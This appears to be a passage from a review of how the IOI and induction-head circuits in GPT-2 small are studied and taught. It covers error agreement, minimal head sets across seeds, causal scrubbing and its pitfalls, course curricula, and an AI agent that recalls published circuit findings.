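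The same comparison shows that much of the circuit's apparent success at reproducing errors (40.6% in the second row) comes from its being less reliable than the model in general. With single ABC prompts as replacements, the circuit ranked the wrong name higher on 40% of the paired errors, but also on 29% of the equally close prompts that the model got right.

### Putting omitted heads back

Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads that would bring the errors back. They counted a head at a particular token position as one part of the circuit, which gave them 3,574 parts to choose from. The search rewarded reproducing errors and penalised losing correct answers or adding many parts. It added 63 parts to the original 26.

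The model made 225 errors on 26,000 held-out prompts. The additions raised the share of these errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, but lowered the share of correct answers it reproduced from 99.34% to 98.93%. This meant 137 more errors reproduced and 106 fewer correct answers. On another 5,200 new prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5 limit the researchers had set.

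In one control, random additions with a similar structure raised error agreement to between 17% and 41%, with a median of 29%. In the other, shifting the original circuit's output toward the repeated name until it lost as many correct answers as the larger circuit gave 20.4% agreement. The particular heads that the search found therefore matter, although restoring almost any omitted heads helps somewhat.

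Most of the 137 recovered errors depend on the object in the sentence. For "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is Sara, but the model gives Courtney a higher probability. The added heads pass on information about the object, which changes what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. Putting only this changed signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors.

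The researchers also made the added heads supply information about "snack" instead of the original object, while the circuit still read the original sentence. This restored the right answer in 107 cases. When they also held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence passes through those heads. The experiment doesn't show which difference between a bone and a snack matters.

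A smaller group of errors involves the right name itself. Five heads in the first layer change the residual vector at IO, which makes the name movers less likely to retrieve the right name and the negative name movers more likely to suppress it. Changing only the keys at IO in this way reproduced 35 of the errors. Two of the five heads, 0.1 and 0.10, were already in the published circuit, but only as heads that detect the repeated name at S2.

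### Does an account of success have to explain errors?

A defender of the published circuit could reply that it is meant to explain how GPT-2 small finds the right name, and that errors on fewer than 1% of prompts are noise. I think this defends the three-step algorithm well. In the recovered errors that the researchers traced, the model still uses the S-inhibition heads and name movers, but other information distorts the signal between them or the name to be retrieved. The additions also more than triple the number of parts, yet improve overall agreement by only 31 prompts in 26,000.

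But "noise" here can only mean influences that the explanation leaves out, because the model always gives the same scores for the same prompt. The held-out results show that some of these influences are regular enough to find. Someone who uses the circuit to predict or diagnose the model's mistakes needs to account for those influences. The circuit is best described as an account of how the model usually succeeds, and a student who reports its faithfulness should also report error agreement.

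### The smallest sets of heads that carry the answer

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that can switch the model's answer. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated. While the model ran on one prompt, they replaced the outputs of a set of heads at END with the same heads' outputs on the other prompt. The swap succeeded if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer.

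In GPT-2 small, three of the four S-inhibition heads (7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) are enough to make the swap succeed more than 90% of the time. With any single head, it succeeds at most 7.3% of the time, and with any pair, at most 46.6%.

The rest of the model runs normally in this experiment, so the name movers can still copy the answer, and the 3 swapped heads only need to affect which name they copy. The result therefore doesn't show that 3 heads can replace all 26. The test also leaves out everything that happens at S2. It does strongly support the S-inhibition heads' published role, using a method that searched all 144 heads without relying on the published classes.

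The researchers repeated the search on five models with the same architecture and training recipe but different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random starting weights:

| Model | Accuracy | Smallest set above 90% | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 90.5% |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 8.4, 10.10 | 96.3% |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 8.0, 10.7 | 90.7% |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 8.7, 10.5 | 97.5% |
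| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 8.6, 10.0 | 90.5% |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 8.7, 9.0 | 95.6% |

In each of the five models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads is sufficient. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so head 8.6 in seed 343 has no special relation to head 8.6 in GPT-2 small. It is more meaningful to compare the layers and the number of heads. All five models need one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, a more regular result than the paper's title suggests. OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately, so its third head may reflect the training recipe and not just the random seed.

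The size of the smallest set also depends on the threshold. At 95% instead of 90%, GPT-2 small needs four of the 14 most influential heads, and the other models need two or three. In seed 21, the best pair's success rate varied between 93.7% and 96.3% over the second half of training, so the smallest set at the 95% threshold went from two heads to three and back to two, while the model's accuracy hardly changed.

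A small sample of prompts can easily give the wrong answer near a threshold. He and colleagues tested claims that were false by half a percentage point, and a simple readout accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. When hundreds of possible sets are compared, the one that looks best has also usually benefited somewhat from luck.

They therefore designed a test that keeps sampling until the evidence for one set is strong enough, with at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim. The number of interventions needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the set's distance from the 90% threshold. GPT-2 small's best set is only 0.5 points above it, and confirming that typically took about 94,000 interventions. Seed 81's best set is 7.5 points above, and about 390 interventions were enough. Showing that three heads is the minimum requires finding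 one sufficient set of three and ruling out every single head and every pair.

### What six different models share

Schiffman's *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (2026) compares models without matching their heads. He looks for a core, a small set of directions in the residual stream along which the activations both vary and affect the answer. He then tests each core in three ways: keeping only the core, removing it, and reversing the activations along it.

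He applied this to IOI in six models, from GPT-2 small to a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. A core at END alone was enough to preserve the answer, but removing it left the behaviour largely intact. He then used a pair of cores, one at S2 and one at END. Between 6 and 51 dimensions in total were enough to preserve the answer, but he needed 16 to 143 for removing them to also bring the model near chance. The gap suggests that the models carry the information redundantly.

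The paired prompts differ only at S2 and the model answers at END, so finding the information at those two positions is unsurprising. Schiffman's stronger result is that a matrix he fitted to predict the END core's state from the S2 core's state also predicts much of the change at END when the S2 core is swapped between prompts. A model's own matrix predicted 77% of that change on average. A matrix from a different model predicted 60% after he aligned the two models' activations, and none of it when the alignment was shuffled.

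Models with different heads seem to pass on the repeated name in a similar way. But a core is less detailed than a circuit. It doesn't show how a model detects the repetition before the information appears at S2, or which heads carry that information to END.

### Which kind of incompleteness

The greedy completeness test and the failed independence test are evidence that the circuit is missing parts. Something outside the 26 heads affects which name the model chooses, at least when the model is damaged, and a longer list of heads could include it.

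The error results also show that the circuit is missing functions. Adding heads to the list does not by itself explain why a bone and a snack lead to different names, and the published algorithm has no step that uses the object. Heads 0.1 and 0.10 affect the answer at IO as well as at S2, so they need a second entry in the list and a description of what they do at IO.

The smallest head sets and the shared cores don't count against the published circuit, because they address different questions about the same behaviour. The smallest head sets show which heads are enough to redirect the answer, and the shared cores show what stays the same when the heads differ. The 13-head circuit is a harder case of several explanations fitting, since it is meant to answer the same question as the full circuit and matches the model's average score more closely. A student can't choose between these two circuits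 by faithfulness alone, and has to compare them after removing the same heads from each.

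## Causal scrubbing of both explanations

The IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness score comes from a test in which the circuit's heads run normally, so a researcher could misdescribe what every head does and get the same score. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method that tests these descriptions as well. A researcher writes an explanation as a graph, works out which activations should be interchangeable if the explanation is true, and swaps them all at once. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

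### Which activations can trade places

An explanation consists of the model, drawn as a graph of computations; a smaller graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand, such as "which name occurs twice"; and a matching that pairs each node of the smaller graph with a node of the model. Model nodes without a match count as unimportant.

This allows two kinds of swap. If a head's job is to compute which name is repeated, its output on one sentence can stand in for its output on any other sentence with the same repeated name. If a head has no partner in the small graph, its output can come from any sentence. The algorithm makes as many swaps as possible, working backwards from the model's output:

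1. Draw a reference example from the dataset.
2. For each important node that feeds the output, draw another example on which its partner in the small graph has the same value. This becomes the reference for that branch.
3. For all the unimportant nodes that feed the output, draw one random example and use their values on it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 further back until every branch reaches the data. Then compute forwards and score the result against the original example's label.

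The unimportant nodes in step 3 share one example so that the result doesn't depend on whether the researcher drew an attention layer as one node or as twelve.

The usual score is the share of performance recovered:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct labels among the examples.

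### A wrong explanation that fails

The inputs in this example are all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 7. The label is 1 if at least one number is above 3, and 0 otherwise. In the model, node A is 1 when the first number is above 3, node B is 1 when the second number is above 3, and the answer is A OR B. The model makes no errors. With shuffled labels, its error rate is 2 × ¾ × ¼ = 0.375, because the answer and the label are each 1 three quarters of the time.

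Suppose a student describes B correctly but thinks A checks whether the first number is odd. For the pair (5, 2), the right answer is 1. Under the student's explanation, A can take its value from (1, 6), because 5 and 1 are both odd, and B can take its value from (7, 0), because neither 2 nor 0 is above 3. Both nodes are now 0, so the scrubbed model gives the wrong answer.

Half of the odd numbers and half of the even numbers are above 3, so the swaps turn A into a coin toss. This matters only when B is 0, which is half of the time, and A is then wrong half of the time. The error rate is 0.25, and the explanation recovers

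$$\frac{0.375 - 0.25}{0.375 - 0} \approx 33\%$$

The correct explanation recovers 100%. An explanation in which A is unimportant also recovers 33%, so the claim about odd numbers adds nothing to the correct account of B. A faithfulness test would leave both nodes running and give 100%.

Students who write their own code should copy the algorithm from the published post, because the sample code in an earlier write-up, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, has a bug. It chooses replacements that agree on the node being computed instead of the node that feeds it. In the toy example, the last node compares the answer with the label and gives an error of 0 on every pair. The code would therefore accept any pair as a replacement, and even the correct explanation would recover 0%.

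### Induction heads, one refinement at a time

The follow-up post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the standard account in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Head 0.0 is the previous token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 are the induction heads. The researchers used passages of web text ending in tokens after which induction tends to help, whether or not induction gave the right answer in that passage.

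The researchers simplified the method by testing which routes into the induction heads matter, but not what the information on each route means. They also simplified it by taking all replacement values for a passage from a single other passage. The intact model's loss was 0.160, and its loss was 0.213 when the induction heads' outputs came from the other passage. These losses define 100% and 0% on their scale.

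In the standard account, only the induction heads' keys depend on an earlier head, 0.0. The table shows how much performance remained when the researchers scrubbed each input separately and then all three together:

| Explanation | Values | Queries | Keys | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
| 1. Add the usual effect of all layer 0 heads | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
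| 2. Also match on up to three tokens | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
| 3. Also leave heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 intact | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Replace step 3 with a simple rule for 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| 5. Also add exceptions for head 0.0 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 89% |

Under causal scrubbing, the standard account of induction heads gives a loss of about 0.194. Some of the people who wrote the original induction heads paper guessed the result roughly correctly when the researchers described the experiment to them.

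Refinement 1 gains 27 points. Layer 0 heads often attend partly to the current token, which changes that token's vector in a predictable way, and the induction heads seem to have learned to read the changed vector. The researchers kept this effect but took the layer 0 attention weights from the other passage, so the induction heads couldn't rely on how those weights vary with the text.

Refinement 2 gains 14 points by letting queries and keys use the last three tokens. This helps with words such as "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into " D", "urs" and "ley", because an earlier " D" followed by "urs" is better evidence for "ley" than "urs" alone.

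Refinement 3 gains another 15 points. Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to some extent 0.1, attend to every earlier copy of the current token. They are in layer 0, so an earlier " Democratic" gives them the same value vector as the current one. But the copies' positions vary between texts, so attention weights from another passage point to the wrong tokens. Leaving these heads and 0.0 intact avoids this mismatch but makes the explanation less specific.

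Refinement 4 is more specific. In the queries, it treats heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 as if they always attended to the current token, and it scrubs 0.0 again. It recovers 86%, five points less than refinement 3 but ten more than refinement 2.

Refinement 5 gains three percentage points by allowing for cases where the previous token head attends to a different token. For example, the head attends from "ve" back to "I" in "I’ve" when the apostrophe is curly, because a curly apostrophe takes two tokens. It also attends two tokens back when the previous token is "a". The researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical groups and swapped attention weights only within each group. They call this rule "clearly somewhat wrong", since the atypical group mixes several behaviours. The post reports a gain for keys from 94% to 97%, but its results show 91% to 94%.

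Most of the missing performance was in the queries and keys, so the standard account is much better at describing what these heads copy than what determines where they attend. From refinement 1 onwards, the shortfall with all three inputs scrubbed is close to the sum of the separate shortfalls. In refinement 2, for example, the separate shortfalls are 3, 13 and 9 points, and the combined one is 24. A student can therefore use the separate scores to decide what to refine next.

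A higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation. An explanation that treats every node as important and allows no swaps recovers 100% but gives no information about the model. The score also depends on which loss counts as 0%. If that baseline came from shuffled labels, and they gave a loss of 5 on these passages, the standard account would recover over 99% with the same scrubbed loss of 0.194.

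### The name circuit at 50% and 22%

Variengien, one of the researchers who mapped the IOI circuit, later applied causal scrubbing to it and posted the results in a comment. He paired each of 100 sentences with another that used the same template but different names. For routes outside the explanation, he used values from the second sentence.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs between circuit heads | run normally | scrubbed |
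| Name movers' keys and values | can use any MLP on the circuit's routes | can use only the first MLP at the two names |
| Logit difference left | 1.854 | 0.831 |
| Share of the original | 50% | 22% |

The second test is looser in one respect, because it leaves some inputs to the circuit unrestricted, such as the S-inhibition heads' queries.

These informal results vary widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the scrubbed model would prefer the wrong name on about a fifth of the sentences in the first test and more than a third in the second. With 100 sentences, the standard error of each average is about 6 points, so the gap between 50% and 22% is unlikely to be due to chance. The comment gives the same standard deviation in logits, 2.127, for both tests, but 64% of the original would be about 2.4, so one of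 the figures is probably wrong.

The 50% is compatible with the 87% faithfulness score because the two tests hold different things fixed. Both let the MLPs run, but they differ in two other ways:

| | Faithfulness test | First scrubbing test |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement values | averages over ABC prompts | values from one other sentence |
| Routes between circuit heads | all of them | only those in the published diagram |

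The replacement values could explain much of the gap, since the same 26 heads also scored much lower when Zhang and colleagues used outputs from one ABC prompt instead of ABC averages.

The faithfulness test also leaves routes open that aren't in the diagram, so the 87% is evidence for the list of heads. The 50% also tests the arrows between them.

One difference probably helps the circuit in the scrubbing tests: unlike an ABC prompt, the second sentence also repeats a name.

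Variengien's best guess is that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small does the task, but that many other paths matter too. The results made him less confident in the explanation, though not enough to strongly question the paper's claims.

### Wrong explanations that pass

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tried the method on small graphs whose correct explanation they knew. One graph added four digits in a fixed order. They tested explanations proposing each of the 24 possible orders, and those with more steps wrong generally got worse losses, as they should.

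Other wrong explanations passed because their errors cancelled. In one case, the task was to add a list of numbers that always ended in −1 or 1, and the model's answer was always 2 too high. The wrong explanation treated the last number as unimportant. Swapping that number has no effect on half of the examples, reduces the error from 2 to 0 on a quarter, and increases it from 2 to 4 on the remaining quarter. The average error stays at 2, so the explanation recovers 100%.

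Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on each example, which reveals the cancellation in this case because the average absolute change is 1. They think cancellation is more likely when the model performs poorly, since swaps then have more room to improve it. But it can also happen on the IOI task, because a logit difference can always rise further. Redwood Research gives the example of the negative name movers, which hurt performance. Leaving them out of an explanation can make up for missing some heads that help.

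The proposed remedy is to have an adversary try to change the score by making the explanation more specific. For example, if adding the negative name movers to the explanation changes the score a lot, the original left out something that matters.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory of causal abstraction, a related approach that also uses swaps that should change the answer. The experimenter makes the same change in the model and in the explanation, then checks whether their outputs change in the same way. In the example above, changing the last number from −1 to 1 raises the model's answer by 2 but leaves the explanation's unchanged, so the explanation fails.

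Causal scrubbing also depends on the dataset. With only ABBA sentences, explanations based on "the name that occurs once" and "the first name" would allow the same swaps and so get the same score. The method needs other examples on which a node has exactly the same value, and these may not exist for a rare combination of names and positions or for a quantity that varies continuously.

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues also object that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two algorithms with the same outputs, such as two ways of sorting a list. According to a reply, this holds only if the explanation treats the whole sort as one node. If the explanation lists the steps of one algorithm and the model uses the other, the explanation should fail the test.

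The amount of computation is also a problem, because the algorithm visits a node once for every path from it to the output. With ten layers of two nodes, each feeding both nodes in the next layer, there are about a thousand paths. In the worst case, the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the explanation. Using one replacement passage for everything, as in the induction experiments, avoids most of this computation but tests the explanation less severely.

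### What a low score means

One commenter on the original post worried that causal scrubbing is too strict a test of whether something counts as a circuit. The reply, in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, is that the swaps follow from the explanation itself, so it is hard to see how the explanation could be true if they ruin performance. That is a good argument against calling an explanation complete when it scores 35%. But a false explanation can still be useful, and the score doesn't measure how useful it is.

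Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, wrote a few months later that he did not really know what scores like 20% or 50% mean. He said he would be inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%. For lower scores, he suggested testing whether the explanation helps with a practical task, such as finding inputs that fool the model. In a later review, he said the method's main contribution was its negative results, which helped convince Redwood to stop working on interpretability. Another commenter replied that the method had worked reasonably well on very small models, including one trained on modular arithmetic.

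### From REMIX to one class session

Redwood first taught causal scrubbing through the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX). Thomas, who co-authored the method, advertised REMIX as a research programme in Berkeley, and Chan and colleagues invited readers to apply if they wanted to try the method in person. Redwood later released its causal scrubbing code, along with REMIX material for learning to use it. Scheurer and colleagues used both the code and the material for their tests.

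The method probably has a small place in current courses, though it is unclear how many still teach it. Shlegeris wrote that few people had built on it, partly because it is moderately annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad. One of the developers advised newcomers to write their own version, since learning Redwood's software was probably not worth the trouble.

A simplified version should fit into one class session with the two-layer ARENA model, whose previous token head is 0.7 and whose induction heads are 1.4 and 1.10. Students can start with the number pairs on paper, then test the standard account of induction:

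1. Choose passages that repeat a block of random tokens, and pair each with another random passage of the same length that has no repeats.
2. Measure the loss on the second copy of the block, first with the model intact and then with the induction heads' outputs taken from the other passage. These losses are 100% and 0%.
3. Scrub the values by giving the induction heads the original token embeddings but layer 0 outputs from the other passage. Do the same for the queries.
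4. Scrub the keys by keeping only the original output of head 0.7 and taking everything else from the other passage.
5. Scrub all three inputs together. Report the recovered share and the average absolute change in loss per token.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with a different layer 0 head in place of 0.7. This explanation is wrong, so its score should drop.

Students with time can repeat the test on ordinary text, where the standard account will probably recover less. In Redwood's experiments, scores fell when the researchers included all tokens instead of only those where induction tends to help.

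The other passage must not repeat at the same distance as the original. If it does, the scrubbed parts of the queries and keys can match each other and make the induction heads attend to the right position, so a wrong explanation could pass the test.

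## How courses use the two circuits, and why these two

Courses differ most in how much of each analysis students redo themselves. ARENA, a full-time programme, gives transformers and mechanistic interpretability one week out of five, according to its report on the May and June 2026 round. arena-in-12-weeks spreads the same notebooks over part-time sessions. Northeastern University's Neural Mechanics course spends its eighth week on circuits. At Heidelberg, Riemenschneider's *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reaches induction heads at the end of a lecture on fundamentals. The TransformerLens notebook is for people working alone.

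| Course | Induction heads | IOI | What students produce | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | notebook 1.2 | notebook 1.4.1 | exercises, and a project in the last week | five days for the whole topic |
| arena-in-12-weeks | week 3 | week 5 | induction scores, then a short patching report | one session of 3–4 hours a week, plus reading |
| Northeastern | only the concept version | main case study | a circuit for puns, then one for a concept of their own | an hour in class, plus a project |
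| Riemenschneider | last topic of a lecture | absent from the slides | answers to discussion questions | part of one lecture |
| TransformerLens | in a separate notebook | the whole notebook | nothing to hand in | self-paced |

Someone can finish ARENA without doing the IOI exercises. A former participant who later taught the interpretability week says its last three days had five or six long notebooks, and recalls seeing only two of them.

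Students in arena-in-12-weeks work in groups of two or three with one shared screen and no teaching assistants, according to the course's *How the course works*. They may open the solutions when stuck, provided they then rederive the result in their own words. The third week requires only the first two of the four sections of notebook 1.2. The other two cover ablation and the weight products, so a student can finish the week knowing where an induction head attends without having tested whether the model relies on it.

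For IOI, the required report contains one layer-by-position heatmap, one result for attention heads, the clean, corrupted and patched scores, and a reason the conclusion might fail on other prompts. The full replication is optional, and so is path patching, the hardest exercise. Direct logit attribution is no longer required, though an earlier version of arena-in-12-weeks counted it as core work and placed IOI in week 9.

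Students in Northeastern's course read about the IOI circuit and then look for a circuit for puns without being given one. In class they spend 15 minutes collecting earlier findings about how a model handles puns, 25 minutes ranking heads with EAP-IG, and 20 minutes testing the top five. The course page calls the test path patching, but the instructions have students patch the outputs of all five heads at once, which is activation patching. Students then consider whether puns have a clean circuit at all.

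Writing an explanation can reveal mistakes that a completed notebook doesn't show. *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024) is a course chapter by two students, with a demonstration notebook and their opinions of the papers. The students describe the previous token head as searching the text for an earlier occurrence of a token, which is the induction head's job. One of them said the induction head's mechanism was the hardest part of the paper.

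### Why these two

Wang and colleagues chose IOI largely because it is a crisp, algorithmic task. They expected such a task to depend on one circuit instead of several and to involve discrete steps, which are more likely to correspond to separate components. Matched sentences for patching are also easy to generate. According to the TransformerLens notebook, the task also suits the logit difference, which needs only two one-token names.

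These advantages don't explain why courses chose IOI over other tasks, because other tasks share them. Haklay and colleagues list published circuits for two other tasks in GPT-2 small, completing acronyms (8 heads in 3 classes) and following a number with a larger one (8 heads and 4 MLPs in 2 classes). Both have a published answer to check against, use the same free model, and are smaller than the IOI circuit, so a teacher who wanted only a clearly defined task and a known result might prefer acronyms.

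IOI has no hardware advantage over the acronym circuit either. arena-in-12-weeks runs its patching exercise on a free Colab GPU, which would also run the acronym circuit.

IOI was worked out early. In a walkthrough with three of the IOI researchers, Nanda called it "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". Wang and colleagues also released their code with a notebook that reproduces some key results. They built the code on Nanda's EasyTransformer library, which he later renamed TransformerLens, and added features to the library. Students therefore use a tool that researchers had already adapted to this task.

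The people involved probably mattered as well. The first paper on induction heads came with exercises. Nanda, who worked on both induction papers, was producing resources to build the field when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the AXRP podcast. He also recorded *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* for people who had not read the paper. ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, led the study of copy suppression in head 10.7. These connections set the two circuits apart from the acronym circuit, though they don't prove that a course picked the two because of who had studied them.

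Induction also leads naturally into IOI. Students can check an induction head in the weights of a two-layer model, then find heads 5.5 and 6.9 doing the same thing in GPT-2 small, and then see those two heads again in the IOI circuit. Nanda told Filan that the circuit from two-layer models had appeared in every transformer his group examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. This is a good reason to teach the two circuits in that order, although it is an inference that courses adopted them for this reason.

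The sequence can also cause confusion, because in IOI the induction heads pass on a pointer instead of predicting the next token. Northeastern's page suggests that in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", induction could also produce " John" as the token that followed the first " Mary", but that token is " and".

### Under the streetlight

Wang and colleagues call their work "streetlight interpretability" because they looked for a behaviour they expected to be able to explain, as someone might search for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is good there. They say IOI is probably unrepresentative, and they suspect that most behaviours of language models come from many heuristics spread across many components. A student whose only examples are induction and IOI could easily conclude that most behaviours have a circuit with named parts.

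Two researchers reviewed the paper for the annual review of the forum LessWrong. Nanda gave it a vote of 9 and called it one of his favourite interpretability papers of 2022. He also found it hard to read and usually recommends other resources for learning its techniques, which is a reason to use the course notebooks.

Lawrence Chan also voted positively, giving it a 4, but had reservations. He had helped answer the paper's peer reviewers and came to think the critical ones were right on several points, including that the paper defined the task incorrectly. These reviewers also questioned its use of an average logit difference instead of an average absolute difference. The conference's chairs asked for a stronger discussion of limitations and fewer overstated claims. Chan added that explaining only a model's successes isn't enough for anyone who wants to understand its failures.

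Research priorities have also changed. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering goals for testable tasks tied to safety problems in current models. ARENA has added material on linear probes, activation oracles and attribution graphs. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* would go further and replace much of the teaching with short research projects.

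These changes weaken the case for spending weeks on a full IOI replication. They matter less for an afternoon of activation patching, because a student can use patching on other models and questions.

### An assistant that knows the answer

In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues tested whether a language model could explain the parts of a known circuit. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts and a list of components. For each component it proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote a description, using about 14 tool calls on average. On six published circuits, its descriptions often matched the researchers' descriptions. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments also often matched them.

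Memory may be part of the explanation. When the researchers asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without giving it any data, it listed heads and their roles. The printed answer includes all three name movers, all four S-inhibition heads and all four induction heads. It also wrongly lists 1.4 and 2.2 as duplicate token heads; 1.4 isn't in the circuit, and 2.2 is a previous token head. GPT-5, which graded the descriptions, also recalled published findings about IOI.

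To see how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy changed little until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. A system that only recited the paper would have been unaffected, so both systems were using the data. The stable scores at lower noise levels could come from memory or from patterns that were still visible through the noise.

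A teacher can't conclude from a correct list of heads that a student ran the experiments. Vocabulary is a poor guide as well, because Claude did not mention recognising the task during its analysis, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's terms. Some changes to the assignment make a memorised answer less useful:

| Change | What still works from memory |
|---|---|
| New names, places or objects | the whole list of heads |
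| Pythia-160M or GPT-2 medium instead of GPT-2 small | the published results for that model |
| Heads shuffled within each layer | the roles and layer numbers |
| A copy of the model trained from a new random seed | the general algorithm |
| A prediction for a new intervention, made before running it | the general algorithm |

Shuffling the heads within a layer is easy because the model adds their outputs together, so reordering them with all their weights leaves its predictions unchanged apart from rounding. Head 9.9 might become 9.4 in one student's copy and 9.1 in another's, and the teacher's list of swaps serves as the answer key. A student could undo the shuffle by matching the weights to the public model, but that takes at least some work. Training a new model from a different random seed avoids the problem, since He and colleagues found that different heads carry the answer in each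 of five retrained models, but someone has to train the model and work out the answer.

An assistant with access to code can run new experiments for a student, so the work may not be the student's own. It is harder for students to delegate making predictions in class or answering questions about an unexpected result.

If courses grade strictly against the published answer, a student could also lose marks for accurately reporting a different result. For example, earlier research had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

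They propose a way to check a grouping of heads without an answer key. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their QK circuits, or their OV circuits, should barely change the model's predictions. They use the size of these changes to compute a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when heads resemble others in their own group more than those in other groups. The published IOI classes scored 0.21, and random groups averaged −0.28. A class could use this score to compare proposed groupings, but it can't show whether a student worked out the grouping or remembered it, since copying the published classes would also score 0.21.

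### Tiny models for the name task

A small model trained from scratch avoids some of these problems. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduces IOI to sequences of a start token, three names, a marker called MID and the answer. After the names A B B the answer is A, and after A B A it is B. With six possible names, there are only 60 sequences. The models have a residual stream of width 8 and no MLPs or layer normalisation.

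A one-layer model with one head gives each of the two names a probability of about 50%. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that the head treats all names alike, puts weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ on the three name positions, and raises each name's logit in proportion to the weight it receives. To get both kinds of sequence right, it needs

$$w_1 > w_2 + w_3 \quad \text{and} \quad w_2 > w_1 + w_3$$

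Adding these gives $0 > 2w_3$, which is impossible because weights can't be negative. A head that lowers the logits instead can put the two names in the right order, but then the four absent names score higher than both.

Two heads in the same layer reach 100% accuracy. The output of one head points mostly along the sum of the two names' vectors, and the output of the other mostly along the right name minus the wrong one. Added together, they leave mainly the right name:

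$$(\text{right} + \text{wrong}) + (\text{right} - \text{wrong}) = 2 \times \text{right}$$

The TransformerLens notebook contains a guess that a one-layer attention-only model could not do the IOI task, because attending 0.3 to each of two copies of " John" has the same effect as attending 0.6 to one. Adhikari's result is a partial exception, because it depends on the repeated name always being in the same place, which isn't true of ordinary sentences.

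On average, the second head puts about half of its attention on the repeated name's last position and most of the rest on the opening name that is not repeated. However, the attention score from MID to an opening name depends only on that name and its position, so for any given pair of opening names, the head must favour the same one whichever is repeated. This casts doubt on Adhikari's interpretation of the averages as showing that the head finds the right name.

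A different behaviour would produce the same averages. Suppose the head attends more strongly to some names than to others, whichever name is repeated. If the stronger name occurs twice, the head attends to its last position. Otherwise it attends to that name in the opening. Averaged over all pairs, the repeated name's last position and the other name's position in the opening each get half of the attention. Students could test for this by plotting all 60 sequences separately, but doing the same for the IOI sentences in GPT-2 small is impractical.

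Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries cut accuracy by about 100%. Removing it from the values cut accuracy by 93%, and removing it from the keys cut accuracy by 27%. The 2025 paper therefore emphasises queries and values, but in the abstract of a later version with the same title, Adhikari (2026) says the layers interact mainly through queries and keys. A student can check this by retraining the model, which takes a few minutes of computing time.

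*Understanding neurons*, part of a list of open research problems, suggests comparing such a toy model with the circuit in GPT-2 small, and training a three-layer attention-only model on IOI to see whether it learns the same circuit. The comparison would show students that a model can solve the same task in more than one way. A toy model gives students less practice with natural text, MLPs and backup heads.

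Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* doesn't use the name task. It releases a small trained model each month, except during a summer break, for people to reverse-engineer. One model counts how many different symbols appear in a sequence of ten, and another finds the largest number in a list. A new puzzle has no published solution for an AI assistant to recall, although it may still guess a plausible algorithm.

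### What students learn

No published study appears to test what students learn from either circuit or to compare these exercises with others. The available evidence covers whole programmes and comes mostly from participants' own ratings.

ARENA reports that participants' average confidence in mechanistic interpretability rose from 3.4 to 6.1 out of 10 in its fifth round and from 3.7 to 6.1 in its sixth. In both rounds, confidence rose more in reinforcement learning and in evaluating language models. Participants in the fifth round estimated that learning the four weeks of material on their own would have taken 9.3 weeks. ARENA's 29 participants in early 2026 rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10. According to *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*, 19 of 21 people completed a course of Saturday sessions in Australia that used ARENA's materials.

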